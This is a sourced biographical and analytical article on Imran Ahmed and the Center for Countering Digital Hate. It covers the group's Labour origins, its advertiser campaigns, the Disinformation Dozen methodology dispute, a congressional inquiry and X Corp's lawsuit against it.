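# Imran Ahmed: from Labour Party adviser to head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate

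## Work for Labour and the founding of CCDH

Imran Ahmed (born September 1978) is a British campaigner and former Labour Party adviser. He is the founding chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit with offices in London and Washington that publishes research on online harm and campaigns against it. CCDH became known for criticising social media companies and has since criticised AI chatbots too. In December 2025 the US government imposed a visa sanction on Ahmed over this work.

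Three terms come up often in arguments about CCDH. Deplatforming means removing a person or group from an online service. Demonetisation means cutting off the advertising income of a website, account or channel. Content moderation means a platform's decisions about which posts to remove, label, limit or leave up.

Much of the British argument over CCDH is about its origins, because Ahmed came to it from one side of a bitter fight inside the Labour Party.

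### Adviser in Parliament

Ahmed holds a Cambridge MA in social and political sciences, according to *Imran Ahmed, Chief Executive Officer*, a 2021 US Congress witness biography. Victim Support, a charity of which he was a trustee, says he first worked in strategy, digital and marketing roles in the private sector, then spent several years as a political adviser in Parliament on justice, communities, local government and foreign affairs. It gives no dates, but these subjects match the briefs of the two MPs he worked for. Andy Slaughter, MP for Hammersmith, was a shadow justice minister (an opposition spokesman on justice) from 2010 to 2016. Hilary Benn was shadow communities and local government secretary from 2011 and shadow foreign secretary from May 2015.

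In June 2016 Jeremy Corbyn, Labour's left-wing leader, dismissed Benn, and much of the shadow cabinet resigned. Angela Eagle, the shadow business secretary, was among those who resigned. On 11 July she launched a leadership challenge with Ahmed as her head of communications. She withdrew eight days later in favour of another candidate, who lost to Corbyn.

A broken window became the subject of a long dispute. BBC News' *Window smashed at Labour MP Angela Eagle's Wallasey office* reports that someone broke it between 5pm on the day Eagle launched her short campaign and 9am the next morning, in the building in Wallasey, Merseyside, that housed her constituency office. Ahmed issued a press release headed "Violence and threats in past 24 hours", in which he wrote that a brick had gone through the office window. Some Corbyn supporters replied that the window was in a stairwell of a building full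 of unrelated companies, and accused Eagle's side of smearing them. When a Guardian journalist questioned Ahmed's version, he barred constituency office staff from talking to the journalist.

Labour's investigators largely supported Eagle's account that October. They had evidence from 100 witnesses and judged it "highly likely" that the brick was related to her challenge, according to the leaked report covered in HuffPost UK's *Angela Eagle Was Target Of Homophobic Abuse And Brick Attack*. The window was between two Labour offices. The only other occupant was the landlord, who had registered several companies at the address, which started the rumour about unrelated businesses.

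The evidence of abuse was even stronger. Party members had sent Eagle hundreds of abusive and homophobic messages, as The Guardian reported in *Angela Eagle received hundreds of homophobic messages from Labour members* (2016). The investigators also described "a significant amount of abuse" against her office, as quoted in PinkNews' *Labour Party report confirms Angela Eagle was targeted by homophobic abuse* (2016). Staff had unplugged the phone because of intimidating calls, and Eagle had received a death threat. Ahmed was therefore right about the climate and probably right about the motive. His wording was slightly inaccurate, because the window was between two offices, and "highly likely" was an inference from the window's position.

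Ahmed was still advising Labour in Parliament in March 2017. The following year he and Eagle published *The New Serfdom*, whose title plays on Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Hayek had warned that state planning of the economy would cost people their freedom. Eagle and Ahmed argued that decades of free-market policy had instead taken that freedom away, through insecure work and widening inequality, and that Labour should respond with democratic socialism. Ahmed opposed Corbyn's leadership, but he did not defend the free-market economics that Corbyn attacked.

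### The founding dates and the first directors

Ahmed traces CCDH to 2016, the year of the Eagle campaign. Skoll Foundation's *Imran Ahmed*, a biography on the American charitable funder's website, says he started CCDH that year because of the rise of antisemitism on the British left and the murder of his colleague Jo Cox, a Labour MP whom a white supremacist killed during the referendum campaign on European Union membership. Complaints of antisemitism continued throughout Corbyn's leadership, and in October 2020 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, found that Labour had broken the law in its treatment of Jewish members.

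Some sources give other dates. Ahmed's LinkedIn profile listed him as a director of CCDH from December 2017, according to Paul Holden, an investigative journalist whose book *The Fraud* (2025) is a hostile history of the group around Keir Starmer. Holden (2025) points out in *The Fraud serialisation, Part Nine* that no company of that name existed then. The legal dates come from the company's entry in the official British register, Companies House's *CENTER FOR COUNTERING DIGITAL HATE LTD*.

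| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Ahmed starts CCDH, by his biography | Skoll Foundation |
| December 2017 | Ahmed becomes a director, by his LinkedIn profile | Holden |
| 19 October 2018 | Incorporation as Brixton Endeavours Limited | Companies House |
| 30 August 2019 | End of the old name and start of the present one | Companies House |
| September 2019 | Public launch with a pamphlet, *Don't Feed the Trolls* | Holden |
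| 9 September 2021 | Ahmed joins the company's board | Companies House |

Most likely, the idea for CCDH dates from 2016 and the organisation from 2018. Ahmed's more recent interviews support this. According to Holden, Ahmed says in them that the idea came to him in 2016, while he was working with Eagle.

Companies House records show that Brixton Endeavours had one director, Morgan McSweeney, for its first eleven months. He was then running Labour Together, a think tank close to the MPs who wanted to take the party back from Corbyn, and he later became Starmer's chief of staff. Three more directors joined on 19 September 2019: Siobhan McAndrew, a university lecturer; Kirsty McNeill, a charity executive; and David Roberts. Some accounts name these three and McSweeney as CCDH's founders, but the three joined the board almost a year after the company was incorporated. McSweeney left the board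 on 6 April 2020, two days after Starmer won the Labour leadership.

Ahmed himself was appointed seventeen months later. The gap proves little about who ran the organisation, since the chief executive of a British nonprofit is often an employee with no seat on the board. But it does mean that his LinkedIn claim to a directorship from 2017 has no legal basis.

### Stop Funding Fake News and The Canary

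CCDH's first campaign, Stop Funding Fake News, began before CCDH had its name. It went public on 5 March 2019 with a series of Twitter posts to advertisers, according to Holden (2025) in *The Fraud serialisation, Part Ten*. Its model was Sleeping Giants, an American campaign that had persuaded companies to pull their adverts from the right-wing site Breitbart News. Stop Funding Fake News initially named four British websites: Evolve Politics and The Canary on the left, and Westmonster and Politicalite on the right.

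The Canary started in 2015 and supported Corbyn. It drew more than 7.5 million views a month by July 2016 and at one point employed 25 editorial staff. Its advertising left it vulnerable. Networks place most online adverts automatically, so companies may not know which sites carry theirs, and a campaign can do a site a good deal of damage by telling them.

The organisers first collected articles and old social media posts by a site's writers and published them in long threads as evidence of fake news or bigotry. Supporters then looked for adverts on the site and publicly sent screenshots to the advertisers. On 25 March 2019 a small pseudonymous account sent one to the charity Macmillan Cancer Support, whose appeal for donations had appeared under a Canary article about a former Labour MP. Rachel Riley, a television presenter and the campaign's best-known backer, amplified the message the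 next day. Within hours Macmillan announced that it was removing the advert while it reviewed the platforms it used (Holden 2025, *The Fraud serialisation, Part Twelve*). About 40 brands and charities, including eBay, Adobe and Manchester United, eventually stopped advertising on sites the campaign had named.

The Canary reports that on 2 August 2019 the campaign was celebrating the site's downsizing. It blamed the cuts on both the campaign and changes to Google's and Facebook's algorithms, and no one has established how much each contributed.

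The Canary rejected the charges. It said that it objected to a state's actions, not to Jews as a people, and that its accusers had "weaponised" the term antisemitism for political ends. Holden, whose book The Canary serialised and who is therefore not neutral, also defends its record. The site had been a member of Impress, an officially recognised press regulator, since 2017, and Impress had upheld two of the eighty complaints against it. One concerned The Canary's false claim, in a headline, that the BBC's political editor was speaking at a Conservative conference. The Canary had published the article before the BBC replied, and it put the correction at the bottom, although Impress thought it should have been at the top.

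That was a real error, but the campaign had defined fake news as "lies & deliberate misleading", and a corrected mistake is poor evidence of intent to mislead. The antisemitism charge rested on headlines that dismissed complaints against Corbyn's party as smears, and on staff members' personal posts, one of them nine years old. The campaign had outside support for this charge. In August 2019 the Community Security Trust, a charity that monitors antisemitism in Britain, alleged that Canary articles had fed antisemitic networks online. Holden disputes that too, and notes that some of the articles reported the views of left-wing Jews.

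The anonymity is harder to defend. The organisers wrote on their website that naming themselves "could put our activists at risk", and in April 2019 the *Jewish News* described them as a small group of friends. Fear of harassment was a reasonable motive for caution, given what Eagle's office had been through. But anonymity also kept readers and advertisers from learning that a Labour adviser was behind a campaign against a pro-Corbyn website. On the day of the European elections in May 2019, the campaign also urged people not to vote for those who "spread lies, bigotry or hate", and it named a Brexit Party candidate among them. It did not disclose its tie to CCDH until May 2020.

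### The Labour Together dispute

Holden (2023) argued in *The "UK Files"*, and again in the book, that Labour Together "incubated" both CCDH and Stop Funding Fake News under McSweeney to break the media that sustained Corbyn. He says Labour Together was failing to declare donations as the law required at the time. Vashti's *How Labour Together is falling apart* puts the undeclared sum at £730,000.

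Parts of this account are well documented. Brixton Endeavours shared an address with Labour Together, and in January 2019 Ahmed moved his own company, Labour Campaigns, to the same address. Registration data for the Stop Funding Fake News website included his name and personal email address. McSweeney listed a CCDH directorship on his LinkedIn profile for years. Holden also has leaked Labour emails from 2021 in which Steve Reed, a Labour MP, drafted a speech saying he had "helped establish" CCDH and had reported the antisemites it found among Labour members "immediately for expulsion". His account of Labour Together's role relies on an internal briefing by Mumford, a correspondent of Reed's. Holden says the resources CCDH received included office space and help with raising start-up funds.

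The evidence on motive is mostly second-hand but consistent. Holden quotes the journalists Gabriel Pogrund and Patrick Maguire on a February 2019 meeting at Labour Together's offices, where McSweeney and Ahmed asked Riley to be the face of a campaign to defund The Canary. Another journalist, Anushka Asthana, reports that McSweeney warned colleagues, "Destroy The Canary, or The Canary destroys us". Holden counted 176 tweets about the site between the campaign's launch and the December 2019 general election. *Inside ‘Labour Together’s’ Campaign Against Jeremy Corbyn* (2026), a partisan article in Consortium News, describes internal documents showing that Labour Together polled party members and saw The Canary's standing with them as a political problem.

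Holden's account is weakest on funding. He writes that Labour Together was "presumably" spending undeclared funds on the campaign, but this is a guess, and no document he cites traces a payment. CCDH named five charitable foundations as its funders at its public launch, though it took the list down in June 2020. Holden also overstates his case when he calls Ahmed's allegations of abuse during the Eagle campaign "unsubstantiated", because Labour's investigators had substantiated much of what he alleged.

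Labour Together has reportedly said that it had "nothing to do" with CCDH, which is difficult to reconcile with the shared address and the sole director. The Guardian carried a narrower defence in October 2024, that McSweeney had helped Ahmed by "providing a shell company to house the organisation" and had no operational role. The company records are consistent with that defence, but the meeting with Riley is not, if Pogrund and Maguire describe it correctly. Ahmed said in a 2020 talk that Stop Funding Fake News grew out of research by CCDH, while Mumford's briefing gave the opposite order.

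Labour Together paid the public relations firm APCO Worldwide at least £30,000 to look into journalists who were investigating its funding, according to Sharife and Geoghegan in *McSweeney’s think tank paid PR firm to investigate journalists*. Holden, who was one of the targets, writes in *BOOK EXCERPT* that nothing he saw of the firm's work challenged the authenticity of his documents.

CCDH's defenders can answer the charge of factionalism by pointing to the right-wing sites among its first four targets and to its later board members. Jonathan Oates, a Liberal Democrat peer, joined the board in December 2019, and Damian Collins, then a Conservative MP, joined in July 2020, both after The Canary had cut its staff.

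## How CCDH campaigns and how it grew in the United States

Stop Funding Fake News had worked by embarrassing advertisers. From 2020, CCDH put similar pressure on social media companies, and its reports increasingly led with a number.

### The campaign method

In a typical campaign, CCDH chooses a harm, such as vaccine misinformation or climate change denial. Researchers sample posts or accounts and reduce the sample to one memorable figure. CCDH gives the press the figure, then uses the coverage to demand action from platforms, advertisers and lawmakers. CCDH's profile on the donations website Benevity describes the campaigns as rallying the public and advertisers "to pressure social media companies and tech platforms to reform".

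In some reports, CCDH counts who produces the harmful material. In others, it tests enforcement by reporting posts through a platform's own tools and counting how many the platform leaves up. One such audit, run with the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, found that Facebook took no action on 82% of reported posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *Fact Checking Facebook's Latest Disinformation Campaign*. CCDH also uses test accounts, as in *Malgorithm* (2021), for which it simulated Instagram users with different interests and recorded what the app recommended to them. It later tested chatbots in a similar way.

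Ahmed works mostly at the start and end of this process. Leaked minutes from 2024 show him briefing senior staff at planning meetings based on a list of annual priorities. Unnamed researchers do the sampling and coding. Ahmed then signs the report's introduction, gives the interviews, and takes the demands to executives and politicians himself. In June 2023, for instance, he met Linda Yaccarino, then chief executive of X Corp, to discuss its safety work. CCDH's US tax filing for 2024 lists his working week as 80 hours and allocates 80% of his pay to programmes, 10% to management and 10% to fundraising.

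### The Disinformation Dozen

The best-known example is CCDH's *The Disinformation Dozen* (2021), a report on vaccine misinformation published with the campaign group Anti-Vax Watch. It appeared on 24 March, the day before the heads of the big technology companies testified to a House committee. The press release, PR Newswire's *Disinformation Dozen* (2021), attributed up to 65% of anti-vaccine content on major social networks to 12 individuals or organisations.

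CCDH chose the twelve before doing the count, picking people with large followings, a high output or fast-growing accounts. They included Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the US health secretary, and Joseph Mercola, whose website published anti-vaccine articles. One of the twelve entries was a married couple.

For Facebook, researchers collected 483 links posted in 10 private and 20 public anti-vaccine groups, which had between 2,500 and 235,000 members each. They tagged each link that featured one of the twelve or came from a related website. They used CrowdTangle, Facebook's analytics tool, to find how many times people had shared each link anywhere on Facebook. For Twitter, they collected tweets that used anti-vaccine phrases and tweets about vaccines from known activists, then tagged those that named one of the twelve or linked to their sites.

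| Platform | Posts and shares, 1 February to 16 March 2021 | Attributed to the twelve | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 689,404 | 503,896 | 73.1% |
| Twitter | 123,494 | 21,351 | 17.3% |
| Both | 812,898 | 525,247 | 64.6% |

The 65% is therefore a share of the posts and shares in this sample, not of all anti-vaccine content, and it does not directly measure how many people saw any of it. Facebook supplied about 85% of the pooled total, so the headline figure mostly reflects Facebook. The Facebook sample also left out posts without links, which gives more weight to people who run websites than to people who write their own posts or share pictures. CCDH called the sample "representative" but did not show that the 30 groups were typical of Facebook.

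CCDH wrote "up to 65%", but that qualification was easily lost. By July, HSToday, a homeland security news site, was reporting that the "vast majority" of Covid-19 anti-vaccine misinformation came from 12 people.

CCDH wanted platforms to remove the twelve account holders, their backup accounts and the organisations they controlled or funded, including Kennedy's Children's Health Defense. It also asked for a ban on private anti-vaccine groups, warning screens on links to misinformation sites, and corrections shown to users three times as often as the misinformation they had seen.

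At the hearing the next day, a committee asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about the report. Ahmed says that Zuckerberg promised to act but did not. About a month later CCDH published a follow-up count, *Disinformation Dozen The Sequel*, which found that the twelve had since posted 105 pieces of disinformation with up to 29 million impressions. WHYY's *Just 12 people are behind most vaccine hoaxes on social media* reported that Twitter had permanently suspended two of the accounts. In July President Biden and the surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, drew public attention to vaccine misinformation, and the White House cited CCDH's report when it criticized the platforms.

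### Meta's reply

In August, Monika Bickert (2021), then Facebook's head of content policy, responded in *How We’re Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* that the twelve accounted for only about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content on Facebook. She objected that 483 links from 30 groups could not represent hundreds of millions of posts, and added that CCDH had not explained how it chose the groups or decided what counted as "anti-vax".

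These are fair criticisms of the sample, but Meta's 0.05% does not refute CCDH's 65%, because the two figures are shares of different things. CCDH's figure is a share of the times anti-vaccine material was posted or shared, while Meta's is a share of views of all vaccine content, true or false, including posts from health agencies, news reports and people saying they had been vaccinated.

An invented example shows how both claims could be true. Suppose Facebook users saw a million vaccine posts, of which 700 were anti-vaccine, and 500 of those came from the twelve. The twelve would then account for 71% of anti-vaccine views and 0.05% of all vaccine views. But if 10,000 of the million were anti-vaccine, the same 500 would be only 5% of them. Whether both claims are true therefore depends on how much of the vaccine content on Facebook was anti-vaccine, which Bickert did not say. She also gave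 no dates for her figure, so it is unclear whether it covers the weeks that CCDH sampled or a period after Meta had removed accounts.

Outsiders could not easily check how Meta enforced its rules on vaccine content. In June 2021 the attorney general of the District of Columbia subpoenaed the company about this. Meta refused to hand over information about accounts that might have broken the rules or about any action it had taken, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General (2024). The office went to court that November to get the information.

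Other evidence also suggests that a few sources produced much of the material. In a November 2021 statement to a House subcommittee, CCDH (2021) said that on the day the report was released, Facebook had produced internal research showing the report's findings to be "largely correct". Ahmed later said this research showed that a tiny number of accounts produced more than half of the anti-vaccine content on Facebook. That supports the claim that the content came from a small group, but not the 65% figure or the choice of names. John Gregory of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, said in WBUR's *Vaccine Misinformation and a Look Inside the Disinformation Dozen* (2021) that the twelve were among the most prolific sources but "not alone".

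Meta disputed the report but removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts, including at least one linked to each of the twelve. It penalised nearly two dozen more, for example by showing their posts to fewer people. CCDH had wanted them all removed, but Meta left the rest up because they were inactive or, in its judgement, broke few or no rules.

### The move to Washington

By this time CCDH was becoming an American organisation. Its US arm gives 2020 as its year of formation, and the tax authorities recognised it as a charity in April 2021, according to Holdings' *Center For Countering Digital Hate*. Ahmed was living in Washington by December, when CCDH gave Congress a biography that said he advised politicians in the United States, Britain and Europe.

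On 9 December 2021, Ahmed testified to a House subcommittee on consumer protection (transcript in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Holding Big Tech Accountable*, 2024). He told members that social media companies had a playbook of "deny, deflect, delay", and used Facebook's handling of *The Disinformation Dozen* as his example. He accused the company of lying when it called the report's narrative faulty. The accusation went too far, because Facebook could have known that a few accounts dominated and still had sound objections to CCDH's sample.

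His requests were more measured than the report's. He did not call for anyone's removal in his opening statement, and he told the subcommittee that there was "no silver bullet". Instead he backed bills that were already before it:

- The KIDS Act would ban online design features that exploit young people.
- The Social Media Data Act would give independent researchers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, access to data on how adverts target users.
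- The FTC Whistleblower Act would protect and reward employees who report wrongdoing to that agency.
- The DETOUR Act would stop large platforms from tricking users into giving up personal data.

He also supported two Republican bills requiring apps and websites to disclose Chinese ownership or data storage. Asked about whistleblowers, he said that Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked its internal research, had needed lawyers and given up income, and that few people could afford to do the same.

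### Income, staff and funders

The US arm's income has been uneven. These figures come from its tax filings, as republished by the data website Siviq.

| Year | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,471,247 | $633,468 | $837,779 |
| 2022 | $495,986 | $848,891 | −$352,905 |
| 2023 | $2,306,471 | $1,834,921 | $471,550 |
| 2024 | $4,248,552 | $3,431,870 | $816,682 |

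The jump in 2023 came after X Corp sued CCDH that July. In its filing for that year, also on Siviq, CCDH credits media coverage of the case with bringing in a record number of donations. The staff stayed small, with 10 US employees in 2023 and 11 in 2024, while Ahmed's total pay rose from $242,577 to $283,215. CCDH's 2024 spending reflects how important publicity is to its method. It paid two strategic communications firms a total of $393,283 and spent $220,435 on advertising, compared with $26,674 on lobbying fees.

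Much of the American company's money goes to the British one, which charged it a management fee of £455,708 in 2023 and £691,553 in 2024, according to British accounts quoted by Sayer Ji in *Follow the Money*. Ji, who is one of the twelve and a plaintiff in related litigation, calls this a "pipeline" that sends tax-deductible American donations abroad. Both companies disclosed the payments, and it is not unusual for two organisations with the same chief executive to share costs. A better criticism is that the US filings describe the spending only as "resource sharing", so donors can learn little from them about what the money bought.

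CCDH says its money comes from charitable trusts and the public. In 2020 the BBC named the Pears Foundation, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the Barrow Cadbury Trust among CCDH's funders. Ji cites a Washington Free Beacon report that the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network founded by George Soros, gave CCDH $250,000 for 2024. CCDH's 2024 accounts include $1 million of income received in advance, which Ji says was a single conditional grant. US charities are allowed to keep their donors' names out of public filings, so the list of known funders is incomplete.

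### The STAR framework

CCDH's early campaigns often asked a company to remove a particular person, such as the conspiracy theorist David Icke in 2020. In September 2022, CCDH set out a programme for changing the law instead. Its *STAR Framework* (2022), with an introduction by Ahmed, argues that self-regulation has failed because hate and disinformation hold users' attention, which platforms sell to advertisers.

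The S stands for safety by design. Companies would have to assess risks and test safety features before releasing a product, as makers of other consumer goods do. CCDH pointed to Britain's Online Safety Bill, which Parliament passed in 2023 and which sets a duty of care, with financial penalties for companies that neglect it. For the United States, it proposed changing Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, so that people could sue. CCDH (2024) called this immunity a "Get Out of Jail Free card" in that year's version of the framework.

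The T stands for transparency about algorithms, rule enforcement, and advertising. Platforms would publish data on what they recommend and remove, and regulators and courts could demand more. Such a rule would probably have settled the argument over the 0.05% figure.

Under accountability, the A, democratic and independent bodies would enforce these duties, and people would have a way to challenge a company's decisions or its failure to act. Under responsibility, the R, companies and their senior executives would face legal consequences for harm.

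CCDH took its STAR framework to the US government and legislators, as it said in *Biden Administration’s Principles could help make the internet safer for all* (2022). STAR is less personal than a list of twelve names, but it still raises the free speech problem. Much hateful or false speech is legal in the United States, and a company that faces lawsuits over harmful posts has a reason to delete lawful ones too.

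### The Jordan inquiry

On 3 August 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Ahmed accusing CCDH of a role in a "censorship regime". In the letter, reproduced in the committee's *Chairman Jordan Expands Censorship Investigation to Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2023), he demanded CCDH's communications with the executive branch and with technology companies about content moderation, the names of the staff involved, and a list of any federal funding. The request covered the period from January 2015, more than three years before the British company existed. Jordan gave Ahmed two weeks to respond.

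The case behind the letter rests on the First Amendment, which bars the government from suppressing lawful speech, including by coercing a private company to do it. CCDH published a list of Americans it wanted silenced, the White House used that list while pressing the platforms to act, and the platforms removed accounts belonging to people on it. One of them, Kennedy, was running for president by 2023. The case does not depend on CCDH having taken government money or joined a plot. The House Judiciary Committee (2023) said in a letter accompanying a subpoena on 30 August that internal Facebook documents showed the White House had "repeatedly relied" on the report. It added that its inquiry covered intermediaries who might not have fully understood the government's motives. Bickert unintentionally supported this argument when she acknowledged in her post that misinformation had no common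 definition and that expert guidance on Covid-19 had changed.

CCDH's lawyer, Andrew Herman (2023), replied on 17 August that private donors provided all of its funding, that it had never received a grant, contract or donation from the US government, and that it took no money from social media companies. As evidence of bipartisan work, he wrote that the Trump administration's envoy on antisemitism had invited Ahmed to speak at an online conference alongside Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state. Herman supplied no documents, which led to the subpoena. On 29 September CCDH (2023) announced that it had produced the material.

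Herman's reply deals with money and party, but the objection is mainly about coercion, and the important evidence for that concerns the White House and Facebook. CCDH was free to publish its list and to urge officials to read it. If officials then threatened a company, they, not CCDH, violated the Constitution. The courts have not settled whether they did. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled only that the plaintiffs in the main case, which Jordan's letter had cited, lacked standing to seek an injunction. Meta left some of the accounts up, which suggests that it kept at least some discretion.

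Jordan raised the matter again in November 2024, after the journalists Paul Thacker and Matt Taibbi published leaked CCDH documents. The House Judiciary Committee (2024) cited their reporting that CCDH had made it a priority to "kill Musk's Twitter" and had held a private event attended by executive branch staff. Ji, quoting the same minutes, lists the other priorities as advertising, regulatory action in the EU and Britain, and progress towards STAR in the United States. The wording about Twitter fits poorly with Herman's description of CCDH as seeking candid talks with platforms. Jordan also cited an email in which Ahmed flagged accounts for a Twitter executive to act on, but Ahmed sent it in 2020, before Biden took office.

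## X Corp's lawsuit and the US government's case against Ahmed

X Corp sued CCDH on 31 July 2023, three days before Jordan sent his letter. The company runs the social network X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October 2022. It claimed that CCDH had illegally obtained data from the platform and used it in misleading reports that drove away advertisers and cost the company at least tens of millions of dollars.

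### The reports and the data behind them

In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024), Judge Charles Breyer listed three publications that X Corp said relied on improperly obtained data.

| Date | Publication | Main claim about Twitter or its users | Source of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2021 | *The Disinformation Dozen* | Twelve people account for almost two-thirds of anti-vaccine content on social media | Brandwatch |
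| 10 November 2022 | Article on Musk's claim that hate speech had fallen | Hateful language rose in the week in question | Brandwatch |
| 9 February 2023 | *Toxic Twitter* | Ten reinstated accounts will earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising | SNScrape |

For *Toxic Twitter*, CCDH used an automated program called SNScrape to collect data from Twitter's website, a practice known as scraping. SNScrape ran Twitter's own search function and gathered 9,615 public tweets from the ten accounts, which Musk had reinstated after Twitter banned them.

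Brandwatch licensed posts from Twitter and sold software for analysing them. CCDH was never a customer, but X Corp alleged that the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit that did subscribe, had shared its login with CCDH on several occasions since at least early 2021. X Corp added the foundation to the lawsuit a week after filing it. It also alleged that *Toxic Twitter* used Brandwatch's licensed data, but the only reference to Brandwatch that Breyer could find in that report was to a public blog post on advertising prices.

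X Corp said CCDH had cherry-picked its data, labelled opinions it disliked as hate speech, and wrongly implied that people were seeing more hate speech on X. The last complaint has some merit. CCDH's November article counted tweets and retweets, which can increase while views fall if a platform shows hateful posts to fewer people. The dispute with Meta over the 65% figure had involved a similar confusion. *Toxic Twitter* has a different limitation. It covered ten accounts that CCDH picked because they were notorious, so it could estimate what they earned for Twitter but not how common hate speech was across the platform.

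Breyer did not decide whether the statistics were sound. He did not have to, because X Corp had not sued for defamation.

### Anti-SLAPP and the missing defamation claim

A company that says false statements have damaged it usually sues for defamation, but defamation is hard to prove in the United States. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. CCDH argued that X Corp could not meet that standard and did not want its own records on hateful content examined. When Breyer asked X Corp's lawyers why they had left defamation out, they replied that they saw the case as being about contracts and intentional wrongs, and "simply did not bring it".

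X Corp instead made four claims about how CCDH had obtained the data. CCDH asked the court to strike out three of them under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a court quickly dismiss claims over protected speech on public matters. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", a suit that can punish a critic through legal costs even if the critic wins.

Under the law, the defendant must first show that a claim arises from protected speech on a public issue, and the plaintiff must then show that it will probably win. CCDH challenged only the legal basis of the claims, so Breyer took X Corp's factual allegations as true at the second step. The law does not apply to federal claims, so he judged the one federal claim under the ordinary rules for dismissal.

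X Corp argued that the law did not apply because it was suing over the taking of data, not over speech. Breyer disagreed, writing that gathering information for publication is itself protected activity and that whether CCDH gathered it unlawfully was a matter for the second step. X Corp had also traced its losses to what CCDH published, saying that at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's work and at least five more had put planned campaigns on hold. At the hearing, its lawyers conceded that they had alleged no losses that would have occurred if CCDH had scraped the tweets and told nobody.

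### Breach of contract

When CCDH opened a Twitter account in 2019, it accepted terms of service that prohibited scraping without Twitter's consent. X Corp said that CCDH had broken these terms and owed it the lost advertising income.

CCDH replied that its use of the search function was not a breach, that enforcing the ban against such research would violate public policy, and that X Corp could not recover these damages in any case. Breyer accepted the argument about damages and did not rule on the other two, so his decision does not establish that researchers may scrape X.

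Contract law generally covers only losses that the parties could have foreseen when they made their agreement. At the February 2024 hearing, Breyer told X Corp's lawyers that the company could not collect "one dime" unless its losses had been foreseeable, Courthouse News reported. In 2019 Musk did not own Twitter, and CCDH could not have known that a future owner would restore thousands of banned accounts. X Corp answered that its terms were subject to change and that users accepted each new version by staying on the platform. Breyer thought this would make every policy change foreseeable. He added that the terms in force when *Toxic Twitter* came out dated from June 2022, before Musk's purchase.

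This part of the ruling is open to question. Breyer considered whether an organisation like CCDH should have expected in 2019 that it would criticise content on Twitter and urge advertisers to leave. Stop Funding Fake News was doing the same to The Canary that year. CCDH could not have predicted Musk's takeover of Twitter, but it knew how much damage bad publicity could do to a website's advertising.

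The constitutional objection to the damages is stronger, because it does not depend on what CCDH could foresee. Under the First Amendment, a plaintiff cannot avoid the standard for defamation by seeking the same losses through a different legal claim. In 1999, for instance, a federal appeals court refused to let the grocery chain Food Lion recover lost sales after an undercover television investigation of its food handling. Planned Parenthood did recover security costs after anti-abortion activists secretly filmed its staff, because it would probably have needed the extra security even if the activists had never released a video. X Corp was seeking the same kind of damages as Food Lion. It objected that its losses were tangible, but Breyer replied that a loss caused by damage to reputation is still reputational even if it can be measured in money.

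At the hearing, X Corp offered to amend its complaint to add other costs, including staff time spent investigating the scraping and new measures to prevent it. Breyer agreed that these did not raise the same constitutional problem. He still refused to allow the amendment because he saw no threat to private data or to X Corp's servers, given that CCDH had collected a small number of public tweets and described its method in the report. He also suspected that X Corp wanted to prolong the case. The refusal may be the most vulnerable part of his order, since federal courts usually let plaintiffs amend their complaints freely and X Corp had amended only once.

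### Computer access and interference

X Corp brought its federal claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1984, alleging that CCDH had used a borrowed login to enter Brandwatch's system without authorisation. The Act requires a loss of at least $5,000, and X Corp cited the cost of its internal investigation and legal fees. CCDH argued that X Corp had not properly alleged either a lack of authorisation or a kind of loss that the Act covers.

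Breyer ruled only on whether X Corp had alleged a loss that the Act covers. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that the Act covers technological harm, such as corrupted files, and X Corp did not allege that CCDH had changed or deleted anything. The servers also belonged to Brandwatch, not X Corp. Breyer did not decide whether borrowing a login in this way breaks the law.

The two remaining claims, interference with a contract and inducing a breach of contract, alleged that CCDH had caused Brandwatch to break its promise to Twitter to keep the data secure. CCDH answered that it had not made Brandwatch do anything, and that any failure in Brandwatch's security came before the access and made it possible. X Corp maintained that the access itself was the breach, an argument Breyer called "tortured reasoning". He treated the two claims as one and rejected them for lack of causation and because they,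 too, sought damages for advertisers' reactions to CCDH's speech.

On 25 March 2024 Breyer struck out the three state claims and dismissed the federal one. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." In a statement quoted in Axios' *X's lawsuit against hate speech watchdog group tossed by judge* (2024), X Corp repeated its claim that CCDH had obtained data illegally to create misleading research.

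### The appeal and the planning notes

X Corp appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and filed its opening brief on 5 July 2024. It argues that the scraping broke its terms of service and that the resulting research cost it millions of dollars in advertising, according to *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, a case page from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University. The institute, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, have filed a joint brief supporting CCDH. They argue that courts should not enforce a ban on scraping to shut down public-interest research, because outsiders depend on automated collection to study social media.

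That would go further than Breyer did. If the Ninth Circuit upholds only his reasoning on damages, X Corp could still accuse the next researcher of breaking its terms, though it would struggle to claim large sums. One trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, although the EFF wrote after the 2024 decision that it "sets precedent". Some evidence supports the worry about deterrence. In a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which the ACLU's brief cited and Breyer repeated, respondents reported that more than 100 studies of X had stalled, changed direction or ended. Over half of those interviewed said they feared that X Corp would sue them.

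The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026. One judge questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court had not ruled by early December.

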